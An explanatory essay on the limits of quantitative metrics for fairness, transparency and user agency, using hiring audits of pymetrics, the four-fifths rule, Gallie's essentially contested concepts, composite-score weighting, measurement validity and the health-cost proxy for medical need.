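# The limits of measuring fairness, transparency and user agency with quantitative metrics

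## How a value becomes a number

Companies and public agencies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a job interview, a loan or extra medical care. Whether those systems treat people acceptably is a question about values, and organisations usually try to answer it with a calculation. An auditor checking whether a hiring tool is fair compares how often it recommends men and women. A regulator who cares about transparency might score companies on how much they disclose. A product team counts how many people open the settings menu and treats the count as a sign of user agency, which is a person's ability to shape what a system does for and to them in line with their own aims.

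Each of these calculations is a metric, a rule that turns data about a system into a number. Getting from a word like "fairness" to a number like 0.8 takes several steps, and somebody makes a choice at each one. Most disputes about such numbers are about what is lost in those steps and when the loss matters.

### From fairness to a verdict on a hiring tool

Hiring is a useful example because researchers have been able to examine the process of one vendor, pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which screened applicants with pymetrics models.

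Nearly every employer wants to hire fairly, but people reasonably disagree about what that means (philosophers call such a concept essentially contested). Before anyone can measure fairness in hiring, someone has to choose a conception of it, meaning one worked-out understanding. In the United States, regulators and professional bodies have made much of this choice, and *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) shows that they have chosen differently. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, issued its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which require an employer to justify a procedure that produces a large gap in outcomes between groups. The American Psychological Association, in its principles for personnel selection, explicitly rejects the view that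 fairness requires equal outcomes and focuses on whether a test systematically predicts too high or too low for some group. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) reduces the legal question to whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

Individual people also move between conceptions of fairness. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), researchers asked participants to define fairness in their own words. The answers were overwhelmingly about individuals, with similar people getting similar decisions. When participants were then asked what they would need to evaluate a list of candidates, their answers shifted towards comparing groups.

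Suppose the employer settles on equal chances for equally qualified people. This is hard to check because being qualified is a construct, an abstract property that people can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Fairness and need for care are also constructs. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this term from the social sciences into the study of algorithms, along with the term for the next step, operationalisation, which means choosing observable data and a formula to stand for a construct.

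Job applicants assessed by pymetrics played 12 or 16 online games, which yielded data on traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. The employer named at least 50 people who already did the job, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish their play from that of random profiles in its database. The model then gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. Suitability for the job was thus measured, roughly, by how closely an applicant's play resembled that of current staff. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those staff, while pymetrics chose the games and the method.

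Resemblance to current staff is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure. Every operationalisation of a construct needs a proxy, and some are much worse than they look. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that trains a model to predict performance reviews because it has no records of "employee quality" itself. Reviewers often mark some groups down unfairly, so a model can pass every fairness check against the reviews and still reproduce the reviewers' prejudice. Many American health care programmes have used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need, but Jacobs and Wallach point out that two equally sick patients will have different costs if one has worse access to care.

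The formula can also give the wrong result when the data are right. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

The usual metric for the tool as a whole is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision, which at pymetrics was a recommendation. Across all applications, pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90. According to *I think this is fair* (2025), AI experts often choose group metrics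 of this sort because these metrics are easier to implement and common in compliance work.

A ratio of 0.90 can be judged good or bad only once someone sets a threshold, the level that separates a pass from a fail. American regulators set theirs at 0.8. Under this four-fifths rule, a lower impact ratio is evidence of adverse impact, and Bommasani and colleagues also required the gap to be statistically significant. Pymetrics passes on the pooled figures, as the company's own researchers had reported earlier. But the US guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues applied the same formula and threshold to each position, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions with enough data to test.

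(The 0.8 is a different kind of number from the 0.5 at which pymetrics divides applicants into "recommend" and "do not recommend". The 0.5 is a cut-off for people. Moving it changes the selection rates, and so may change whether the tool clears the threshold.)

A failing ratio opens a case without settling it, and somebody then decides what to do about the system. A regulator can investigate. The employer can drop the tool, ask for a new model, or defend the existing one by showing that the procedure is valid and that the business needs it. Raghavan and colleagues add that the employer can still lose if the plaintiff produces an alternative with less adverse impact and little extra cost. Applicants have almost no say in any of this. The records show race for only 40.2% of them, and employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it.

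Organisations seldom follow these steps in order, and they often skip the middle ones. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, describe the temptation to define a concept by whatever is easy to measure, or to leave it undefined and let hired annotators label examples using their own judgment. The main problem is that fewer people can then object to the definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of measuring how much demeaning text a chatbot produces. If the evaluators list the patterns they will count, such as equating a social group with an animal, a colleague can object that the list leaves out common slurs. Hardly anyone outside the engineering team can raise that objection when the definition exists only inside a trained classifier.

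### Metrics, indicators and KPIs

A metric's role depends on how people use it. An auditor who reports the ratio of 0.90 alongside interviews with rejected applicants is using it as an indicator, which is a metric or qualitative finding treated as evidence about a value but not as the value itself. (Measurement theorists, including Wallach and colleagues, use the word more narrowly, for the variables that capture the observable side of a concept.) If the board instead announces a goal of fair hiring and judges its managers by whether the ratio stays above 0.8, the ratio has become a key performance indicator, or KPI, a metric by which an organisation judges whether it is meeting a stated goal. The shared word "indicator" is unfortunate because it hides a practical difference. The auditor can discount the ratio if the interviews contradict it, while a manager who has to meet a KPI has little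 reason to seek out interviews.

The best-known key performance indicators (KPIs) come from consumer software. In a 2018 column for Columbia University's Data Science Institute, Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist at *The New York Times*, quotes a former Google engineer who said that "watch time was the priority" for YouTube's recommendation system and everything else was a distraction. Wiggins calls all KPIs "easy-to-operationalize proxies" for a company's goals or principles. He wants teams to keep checking KPIs against those principles, partly through interviews and surveys, because nobody can know in advance which user experiences will need a metric.

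Engineers have proposed treating other values the same way as fairness. In *The Social Responsibility Stack*, Basir (2025) breaks each value into measurable parts, sets a threshold for each, and has the system trigger an intervention when a measurement crosses its threshold. Basir measures autonomy, for instance, as one minus the share of decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human review or a chance to contest them. In his example of an emergency-room triage system, this score must stay at 0.8 or above. A governance board, rather than the developers, approves the thresholds, with advice from a council of affected people.

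### Where the numbers turn up

Some metrics appear on dashboards. A recruiter at a company that uses pymetrics might see applicants marked red, yellow or green in the company's applicant-tracking software, and a product manager might see the number of monthly active users.

Others come from fairness toolkits, software that computes a set of metrics and often marks each as a pass or a fail. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports results this way, counting any impact ratio below 0.80 as a failure. All three ratios in its table fail, at 0.078 for sex and 0.386 for race on the Adult dataset, and 0.645 for race on the COMPAS dataset. Adult consists of US census records and COMPAS of risk scores for criminal defendants, so neither contains hiring decisions. They may be adequate test data for a new method, but a threshold that regulators wrote for jobs is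 being applied to data about income and arrests, and the results carry the same "fail" label that hiring data would.

Published audits can cover more than the model. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that finds and shortlists candidates through a vendor's platform, TalentClue. The stages included human discretion and the employers' decisions. The audit found that the agency lacked key information about how the platform matches candidates to jobs, so the agency is responsible for outcomes produced by a formula it has not seen.

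Laws and technical standards also contain numbers, which can change after people come to rely on them and may not apply in other jurisdictions. In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the Uniform Guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Other federal agencies may continue to use them. Before the rule was final, National Law Review noted that, according to the EEOC, the change would not affect how those agencies apply the guidelines. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, uses the ratio of selection rates but cautions that a cut-off from US practice may not apply in the European Union.

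### The table of errors

Most metrics of accuracy and fairness come from one small table. Imagine 100 applicants from a single group, of whom 60 are qualified. A hiring tool selects 48 of the qualified applicants and 4 of the unqualified ones.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 48 (true positives) | 12 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Unqualified | 4 (false positives) | 36 (true negatives) | 40 |
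| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

"Positive" here means that the tool selected the person, and "true" means that it was right about them. Four rates follow:

- Selection rate: everyone selected, out of all applicants. (48 + 4) / 100 = 52%.
- True positive rate: qualified people selected, out of all qualified people. 48 / 60 = 80%.
- False positive rate: unqualified people selected, out of all unqualified people. 4 / 40 = 10%.
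- Positive predictive value: qualified people selected, out of everyone selected. 48 / 52 = 92.3%.

These figures describe the same tool on the same day, but different people will care about different ones. The employer sees only the 52 applicants who got through and is probably pleased that 92.3% of them can do the job. A qualified applicant has more reason to care about the true positive rate, which implies a one-in-five chance of being wrongly rejected. Fairness metrics compare such rates between groups. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) treats it as a failure of equal opportunity when a tool shortlists qualified women less often than equally qualified men, which is a gap in true positive rates. Comparing selection rates is a different test, and a tool can pass either test while failing the other.

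The selection rate is easier to compute than the other three rates because it doesn't require knowing who is qualified. The others need the row labels, which aren't available in practice because the employer never learns how the 48 rejected applicants would have done. Researchers therefore use another proxy. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a study of a job-matching system, calculates the true positive rate by treating people who "actually were hired" as the ones the system should have picked. If an employer once turned down a good candidate out of prejudice, this method puts that candidate in the "Unqualified" row of the table, and a tool that repeats the rejection is counted as producing a true negative.

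### Why organisations want numbers anyway

One reason to measure fairness with a number is scale. The positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications each, more than hiring managers could read, and an outsider checking the results by hand would have to read over four million files. Another reason is that numbers allow comparison. Bommasani and colleagues could find the positions with adverse impact only because they could apply the same formula to every position.

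Without a metric, decisions usually depend on somebody's discretion, which has a poor record in hiring. Raghavan and colleagues cite decades of audit studies that found employers discriminating against women and ethnic minorities, and a meta-analysis that suggests little improvement over 25 years. A manager who decides by instinct also leaves no formula to inspect. Basir similarly argues for automatic triggers because a threshold means corrective action no longer depends on ad hoc judgement alone. But a vendor can also claim the prestige of measurement without measuring anything, so I would not push this argument too far.

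Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 vendors in 2019. Eight vendors mentioned bias only in general terms, and three named the four-fifths rule.

Accountability is the most disputed reason for turning a value into a number. From 1966, large American employers had to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers to the EEOC every year. On 8 December 2026 the commission voted 2-1 to end the requirement, as NPR reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). The data alone seldom proved discrimination, but investigators often looked at them first when opening an inquiry. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that erasing the data would make discrimination harder to prove. The chair, Andrea Lucas, replied that the agency can still subpoena figures when it needs them. She also said that companies had misused their data, some by paying hiring managers to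 hit diversity targets, which she regards as unlawful.

The two commissioners were partly discussing different uses of the same numbers. Kotagal defended using them as an indicator, a reason to look more closely at an employer. Lucas objected mainly to using them as a KPI tied to money. Repealing the reporting duty means investigators no longer receive the data routinely, but a company that wants targets can still count its own staff.

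## The argument from contested concepts

Lucas objected to what companies did with their numbers, but another objection applies even to a company that uses its numbers honestly. If reasonable people disagree about what fairness is, a single number can reflect at most one side, and calling that number "fairness" is misleading. The argument relies on an idea from W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), a philosophy paper about words such as "art" and "democracy", whose proper use people keep arguing over even when nobody is confused.

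### Gallie's championship

Gallie explains the idea with an imaginary sport similar to skittles. Every team bowls at the same objects, but one concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others perhaps on height, swerve or spin. The sport has no points or official judges. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters sincerely think theirs does. At any given time, one team has the largest and loudest following. Supporters of the other teams admit this but don't accept that the popular team plays best, and they keep trying to win people over.

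Gallie says that a points system would be difficult or even impossible to run in this sport. Whoever designed it would have to decide how to weigh speed against direction, which is what the supporters disagree about.

An essentially contested concept has to meet seven conditions:

1. People use it to credit someone or something with an achievement they value.
2. The achievement has several parts.
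3. People can reasonably rank the importance of those parts in different orders.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All sides trace the concept back to an original example or tradition whose authority they accept.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or improve the original achievement.

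The first five conditions define the concept. Gallie added the last two to separate real disputes from muddles in which people use one word for two different things.

Fairness in hiring seems to meet the first five conditions. The sixth is harder to establish, because it isn't obvious what shared example the EEOC and the American Psychological Association both draw on. It could be the long history of campaigns against exclusion from work, much like the tradition of revolts and reforms that Gallie cites for democracy. Gallie's closest example is social justice, which people understand either as giving individuals what they merit or as assuring a worthwhile life to everyone who cooperates.

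Jacobs and Wallach use the term more loosely, calling fairness essentially contested because it has several understandings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Concepts and Conceptions* (2004), an introduction for law students, warns that a contested concept need not be essentially contested, since people might eventually agree. The argument about KPIs does not need the stronger claim, because the possibility of later agreement is little help to a manager reading a dashboard now.

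In such disputes, people are usually said to share a concept but hold different conceptions of it. The best-known example is John Rawls's definition of justice, which *Re-engineering contested concepts* (Brun, 2022) quotes. According to Rawls, institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception of justice has to specify which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Almost everybody would agree that employers shouldn't reject applicants arbitrarily, but they would disagree about whether rejecting someone for a two-year gap in employment is arbitrary.

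### The argument in five steps

Applied to KPIs, the argument goes like this:

1. Values such as fairness have several reasonable and conflicting conceptions.
2. Each metric expresses one of them.
3. Choosing among them is a value judgement.
4. People who see only a single KPI can't see that judgement.
5. So a KPI presented as *the* measure of the value misleads them.

None of the premises is silly, but they are not equally strong, and the fourth is the easiest to attack.

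### Is the disagreement real?

One could doubt the first premise by saying that the parties are talking past each other. Gallie considers whether one team of bowlers is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, which would leave them nothing to dispute. He replies that they are still rivals if they all learned the game from the same model and each claims to be carrying it on properly.

Brun is less confident that people who dispute a concept share a common core. Some philosophers rejected Rawls's definition of justice outright, and in debates about freedom people disagree even about the basic structure of the concept. Brun suggests that something less, such as agreement on clear cases, may be enough to keep a debate on one subject. People can argue about democracy if they agree that Sweden is democratic and North Korea isn't.

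Fairness has clear cases too. An employer who throws away every application with a foreign surname is unfair on any conception worth taking seriously. Measuring only the part of fairness that everyone agrees on, as a defender of KPIs might propose, would work, but nobody needs a metric to condemn that employer. Companies and auditors want a verdict on disputed results like the ratio of 0.90 at pymetrics, where one person sees a tolerable gap and another sees thousands of lost chances.

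*I think this is fair* also provides some direct evidence of disagreement. Most participants picked different fairness metrics for different features in the data, whereas AI experts commonly apply one metric to everything. This shows that people's judgements vary, even within one person, but not that all of those judgements are reasonable, and some participants may just have found the metrics confusing. The conflict between professional bodies is better evidence for the first premise because their members have thought about the question for decades.

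### Matching metrics to conceptions

The second premise is too simple. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) traces popular metrics to schools of political philosophy. Egalitarians care about equal opportunity, which computer scientists have translated into equal true positive rates, so that qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group. Liberals in the tradition of Robert Nozick want institutions to treat individuals equally whatever the outcome. Computer scientists have often translated this into equal selection rates, but a model may have to favour individuals from one group to equalise those rates, which would violate the equal treatment the metric is meant to express.

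Other conceptions have no standard metric. Jacobs and Wallach cite the philosopher Richard Arneson, who distinguishes four understandings of equal opportunity. They think metrics that compare groups could capture at most one or two of these. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, finds that fairness metrics focus on how results are distributed and don't necessarily address the causes of discrimination. A selection rate, for example, doesn't measure whether hiring is unfair because of what happened earlier, at school.

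Metrics also contain assumptions that few users would notice. According to *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), the classical metrics built from the confusion matrix treat a favourable decision as equally good for everyone who gets it. This is doubtful for loans, which help borrowers who can repay them but may ruin those who can't. A selection rate counts both groups the same way.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) takes a more optimistic view, presenting the most popular group metrics as applications of one general principle of distributive justice. If that's right, the rival conceptions have more in common than the first premise suggests. But getting a number from the general principle still requires several moral choices, which the framework is designed to make explicit. The second premise therefore needs weakening to the claim that a metric expresses at most one conception,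 sometimes badly, and that some conceptions have no metric. If anything, this change makes the conclusion more likely.

### Which choices are value judgements?

The third premise is mostly right, although not every argument about metrics is an argument about values. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes over how to measure an agreed understanding of fairness from disputes over which understanding to adopt. Two researchers may both want qualified applicants to have equal chances but disagree about whether past hiring decisions are an acceptable record of who was qualified. Better data could settle that disagreement about measurement, but not a dispute over whether fairness requires equal chances for the qualified or equal selection rates. *Fairness vs Performance* points out that most fairness criteria can't be met at the same time, which is why the choice between them is philosophical as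 well as mathematical.

A company that simply follows the law still relies on a value judgement, made by legislators or regulators. If it uses the metric that came with its software, the programmers who set the default made the judgement. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) notes that many scholars also avoid making this judgement themselves, by accepting one of a few widely used measures as the test of whether their system is fair.

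### Showing the choice

The fourth premise is false if it means that a metric must always conceal the choice behind it. The obvious remedy is to say which conception the metric expresses, as Jacobs and Wallach recommend. Compare two lines that could appear in the same company report:

- "Fairness: 0.90."
- "The tool recommended Black applicants at 90% of the rate for White applicants. This figure does not show whether qualified applicants had equal chances."

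The second line is longer and less impressive, but a reader can see what the company measured and ask about what it left out. Reporting a number doesn't require the company to print the first line.

Disclosing the conception behind a metric makes clear what the number measures, but it doesn't give the people affected any reason to accept that conception. The maker of COMPAS and its critics both explained what they were measuring, and they still disagreed about whether the risk scores were fair. Disclosure can also be useless in practice. When a company announces that its tool "satisfies predictive parity", hardly any applicant will know what that means. Jacobs and Wallach object that people who argue about values in mathematical language shut out those whom the system is most likely to affect. They also want a metric to pass tests of validity, including an examination of the consequences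 of using it, so they don't treat disclosure as sufficient.

This supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. A KPI labelled "fairness" will usually mislead readers unless the conception of fairness it uses is stated next to it in words they can understand, whereas one labelled "ratio of selection rates" need not mislead anyone.

### Adding fairness to transparency

A separate argument about scores that combine several values would apply even if everyone agreed on one conception of fairness and one of transparency.

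Suppose an auditor scores two hiring systems from 0 to 100. System A gets 90 for fairness and 50 for transparency, and System B gets 70 and 80. To get a single score for each system, she takes a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on fairness | Weight on transparency | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 74 | 74 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 78 | 73 |

System B scores higher with equal weights, and System A scores higher when fairness has a weight of 0.7, although neither system has changed. The weights set an exchange rate between fairness and transparency. With equal weights, one point of fairness is worth one point of transparency, which is no more neutral than any other rate. With weights of 0.7 for fairness and 0.3 for transparency, one point of fairness is worth 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, points of transparency.

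The choice of scale can change the ranking just as the choice of weights can. If every system on the market scores at least 40 for transparency, the auditor might make 40 the new zero and stretch the rest of the scale to fit. A's 50 then becomes 16.7 and B's 80 becomes 66.7. With fairness still weighted at 0.7, System A now gets 68 and System B gets 69, so the winner changes again. Scaling is also a problem for real metrics. *I think this is fair* notes that some of them have no known maximum, which makes it hard to put them on a common scale.

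The same problem arises within a single value. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) defines "contextual fairness" as a weighted combination of other fairness measures. This lets an evaluator include several conceptions of fairness at once, but someone still has to choose the weights.

Sociologists call this kind of comparison by a common metric "commensuration". Philosophers ask whether a correct exchange rate exists. Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* defines two things as incommensurable when no unit can measure the value of both, and as incomparable when neither is better than the other, they aren't equally good, and no other positive relation of value holds between them.

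People often confuse incommensurability with incomparability, but things that share no common unit of value can still be compared. No unit measures both the value of a new car and the value of a donation to Oxfam, yet the donation may well be morally better. Chang adds that things are only ever comparable in some respect, so "Which system is better?" is an incomplete question until someone says what it should be better for. No weights are needed to rank a system above a rival that it beats on both fairness and transparency, but ranking is harder when each system is ahead on one.

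Even then, the systems might be comparable in a way that a score can't represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* illustrates the small-improvement argument with a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make the legal career better, and most people don't think it would. So the two careers aren't equal either. Chang concludes that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

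A composite score cannot represent parity. In the middle row of the table, A and B tie at 74. If A's fairness rises from 90 to 91, its total becomes 74.6 and it ranks above B, even though a thoughtful person might still be unsure which is better. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) finds the same limitation in AI agents that choose by optimising several objectives together, which are structurally unable to identify options as incommensurable.

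Not all philosophers accept the small-improvement argument. Some think one option is better but we don't know which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is a vague word with borderline cases, like "bald". Neither view helps the auditor set her weights. If a correct exchange rate exists but nobody knows it, she has to guess, and if the answer is vague, a figure with a decimal place is too precise.

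Composites can still be useful. Chang allows that methods such as cost-benefit analysis may serve as "crude heuristics", and a composite could reasonably help a buyer cut forty systems down to five. But it is much weaker evidence that the first-ranked system is better than the second, particularly if a small change in the weights would swap them.

### Values as things to optimise

Some critics go further and object to using values as targets at all. Ruth Chang has made this argument about AI for several years. A piece in the New Statesman (2021) put it as "There is no meterstick of human values", and in Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she attributes the mistake to assuming that one value must always be better than, worse than or equal to another.

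In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Sonja Schmer-Galunder (2026) thinks that developers too readily make three assumptions: that they can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the quantities capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value is suitable to optimise. She challenges the first with an old philosophical example. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, and only someone who knows the situation can tell them apart. A record of what people clicked similarly lacks the context needed to interpret it.

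She argues against the third with the history of German scientific forestry, taken from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Foresters in the eighteenth century planted timber trees in regular rows and cleared away the undergrowth. Timber production and revenue rose, but over several generations the soil deteriorated, storms and disease did more damage, and foresters had to bring back birds and insects artificially.

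The forestry story is a good warning about measures that people try to maximise, such as YouTube's watch time. It applies less well to the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum and doesn't reward employers for exceeding it, though minimums can distort behaviour too. Schmer-Galunder still supports measurement, and one of her proposals is to define better metrics that would cover the conditions for long-term flourishing as well as end goals. She describes an alternative in which anthropologists spend one to three years living among the people they study, but acknowledges that it is impractical.

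### The case for explicit numbers

The best defence of metrics begins by comparing them with the human discretion that would replace them. If a manager rejects an applicant as "not a good fit", the applicant can't find out how much weight the manager gave to her accent, and the manager may not know either. Employers' discretion has a bad record, and its ambiguity makes discrimination hard to prove.

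Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can improve on this. With the right legal requirements, investigators can examine an algorithm's whole decision process, which they can't do with a manager's mind. Building an algorithm also forces people to be specific, which exposes trade-offs between values that they could otherwise leave vague. The paper is about algorithms that make decisions, but the same reasoning applies to metrics that judge those algorithms. If an auditor uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a critic can recalculate with others and show that the winner changes, which isn't possible when a committee says only that it "balanced fairness and transparency".

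By choosing System A, the committee commits itself to a view about these two systems, whereas fixed weights commit the auditor to the same trade-off for every pair of systems she scores. A defender of fixed weights would therefore go a little too far in saying that the committee has an exchange rate too and merely leaves it unstated. The committee can respond to something unusual in the next case, but it can also use that freedom to favour a friend's company, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it was doing.

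The defence succeeds against anyone who wants to replace metrics with unexplained judgement, but it helps much less when a company reports one number called "fairness". Kleinberg and colleagues make the benefits conditional on safeguards, and a critic can challenge a number only if she knows how it was calculated. A composite with unpublished weights is about as hard to examine as the manager's hunch, and it looks more scientific. The contested-concepts argument still shows that the company owes people an account of which conception of fairness it chose, and that passing its own test doesn't refute someone who holds a different conception.

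Critics differ over what else the company should do. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* objects that standard definitions of fairness, privacy and transparency make a technology seem to embody those values already, and asks for definitions suited to each setting. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, accepts that developers have to reduce contested concepts to categories, but says they should limit the system's scope, document their reasons, record known alternatives and dissent, and give the people affected a right to appeal or to have the category revised.

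One of Mushkani's cases shows how dissent can disappear even from a careful project. Thirty community organisations helped to define what makes a public space inclusive. Participants produced 634 initial concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. Participants then compared pairs of images, and the developers used majority votes on 37,710 comparisons to train an image generator. People favoured the trained model's images more often than the original's. But neutral answers remained common. They could mean that an image was ambiguous, that its merits balanced out, or that "inclusive" depended on who was using the space. The training method could not use those answers because it needed a preferred image and a rejected one. The developers could still publish the number of neutral answers for each criterion next to the model's score.

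## Accuracy, and whether a metric measures what it names

Suppose that 1,000 people claim a welfare benefit and 20 of them commit fraud. A system that flags nobody is 98% accurate, because it is right about the other 980, but it is useless for detecting fraud.

The 98% figure is correct but would mislead almost anyone who read it, even though accuracy looks like the least contested of the values that companies report. Nobody wants more wrong answers, whereas people disagree about what fairness requires. The reasons the figure misleads also apply to metrics of every other value.

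Compare a second system that flags 55 people, 15 of whom are fraudsters:

| | System that flags nobody | System that flags 55 people |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters caught | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Honest people flagged | 0 of 980 | 40 of 980 |
| Correct decisions | 980 | 955 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 95.5% |

The useless system scores higher because accuracy counts every error equally, so missing one fraudster counts as much as investigating one honest person. The second system catches 15 more fraudsters but puts 40 more honest people under investigation. An agency should prefer it if catching one fraudster matters more than sparing 2.7 honest people (40 / 15), and people could reasonably disagree about whether it does.

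An auditor can deal with this by reporting more than one rate. The second system has a true positive rate of 75%, compared with zero for the first, but its positive predictive value is 27%, so about 73% of the people it flags are flagged wrongly.

The agency can check predictions only against the 20 frauds its investigators found. If another 10 claimants cheated and nobody noticed, the first system is really 97% accurate, and the second may have been marked wrong for flagging people who were guilty. Engineers call the record they check predictions against the "ground truth", and each entry in it a label. A published accuracy figure is the rate at which a system agrees with those labels, so it can be high when the labels are wrong.

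### Reliability

One can check whether a measurement is consistent before asking whether it is right. If the thing being measured has not changed, measuring it again should give roughly the same result. Jacobs and Wallach call this property test-retest reliability.

Many American school districts use value-added models, which estimate how effective teachers are from changes in their pupils' test scores. Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* describes Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with more than 26 years of experience, who scored 6 out of 100 on one of these models and 96 the next year. A teacher's effectiveness can change, and a teacher can have a bad year, but it is very unlikely that an experienced teacher went from nearly the worst to nearly the best in twelve months. The change in his score almost certainly came from something other than his teaching.

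Reliability is necessary, but it isn't enough. A simple model of measuring someone's height shows why:

measured height = true height + error

Averaging many measurements brings the result closer to the true height if the errors scatter evenly around zero, but it doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, the men more often and by more. Those men would probably give the same inflated figure if asked again a week later, so their answers would be reliable but wrong, and the size of the error would depend on gender. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, makes the same point about benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to score models. A benchmark can keep producing the same score while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover.

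Reliability checks take little effort, though, and they catch mistakes. The developers of Universal Credit could have checked whether a claimant's calculated monthly income changed depending on which day the month began. Jacobs and Wallach think this might have exposed the fault that made people lose their benefits.

### Seven questions about validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the construct in its name. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and each comes down to a question that someone without statistical training can ask. Here they are with teacher scores as the example:

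1. **Face validity: do the results look plausible?** Clifford's jump from 6 to 96 doesn't.
2. **Content validity: does the metric cover the whole construct, and only that?** Pupils' test results leave out a lot of what good teachers do.
3. **Convergent validity: does it agree with other good measures of the same thing?** Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low score although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought she was excellent.
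4. **Discriminant validity: is it picking up something else?** One widely used model gave consistently lower scores to teachers at schools with more poor or non-white pupils. Better teachers may avoid those schools, but the model may also be measuring the pupils' circumstances.
5. **Predictive validity: does it predict related things that nobody used to calculate it?** A good measure of teaching might predict how many pupils choose to continue with the subject.
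6. **Hypothesis validity: do the numbers fit what people already have good reason to believe?** If teachers usually improve in their first few years, their scores should rise.
7. **Consequential validity: what happens when people use it?** Some districts fired teachers with low scores, and schools began teaching to the test.

Jacobs and Wallach admit that it can be hard to distinguish predictive validity from hypothesis validity, and some researchers merge the two.

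### Cost of care as a measure of need

The best-known failure of validity in a deployed algorithm is the use of health care costs as a measure of health care needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could study it in unusual detail in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* because they had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later medical records.

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose patients. Software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The algorithm in the study used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the total cost of their care the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified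 for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the software prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues examined 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both groups, so an auditor who checked only the accuracy of its predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

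At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, and to Black patients' worse treatment by doctors and lower trust in them.

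The researchers simulated a programme without the gap to see how much this mattered. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on each side were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

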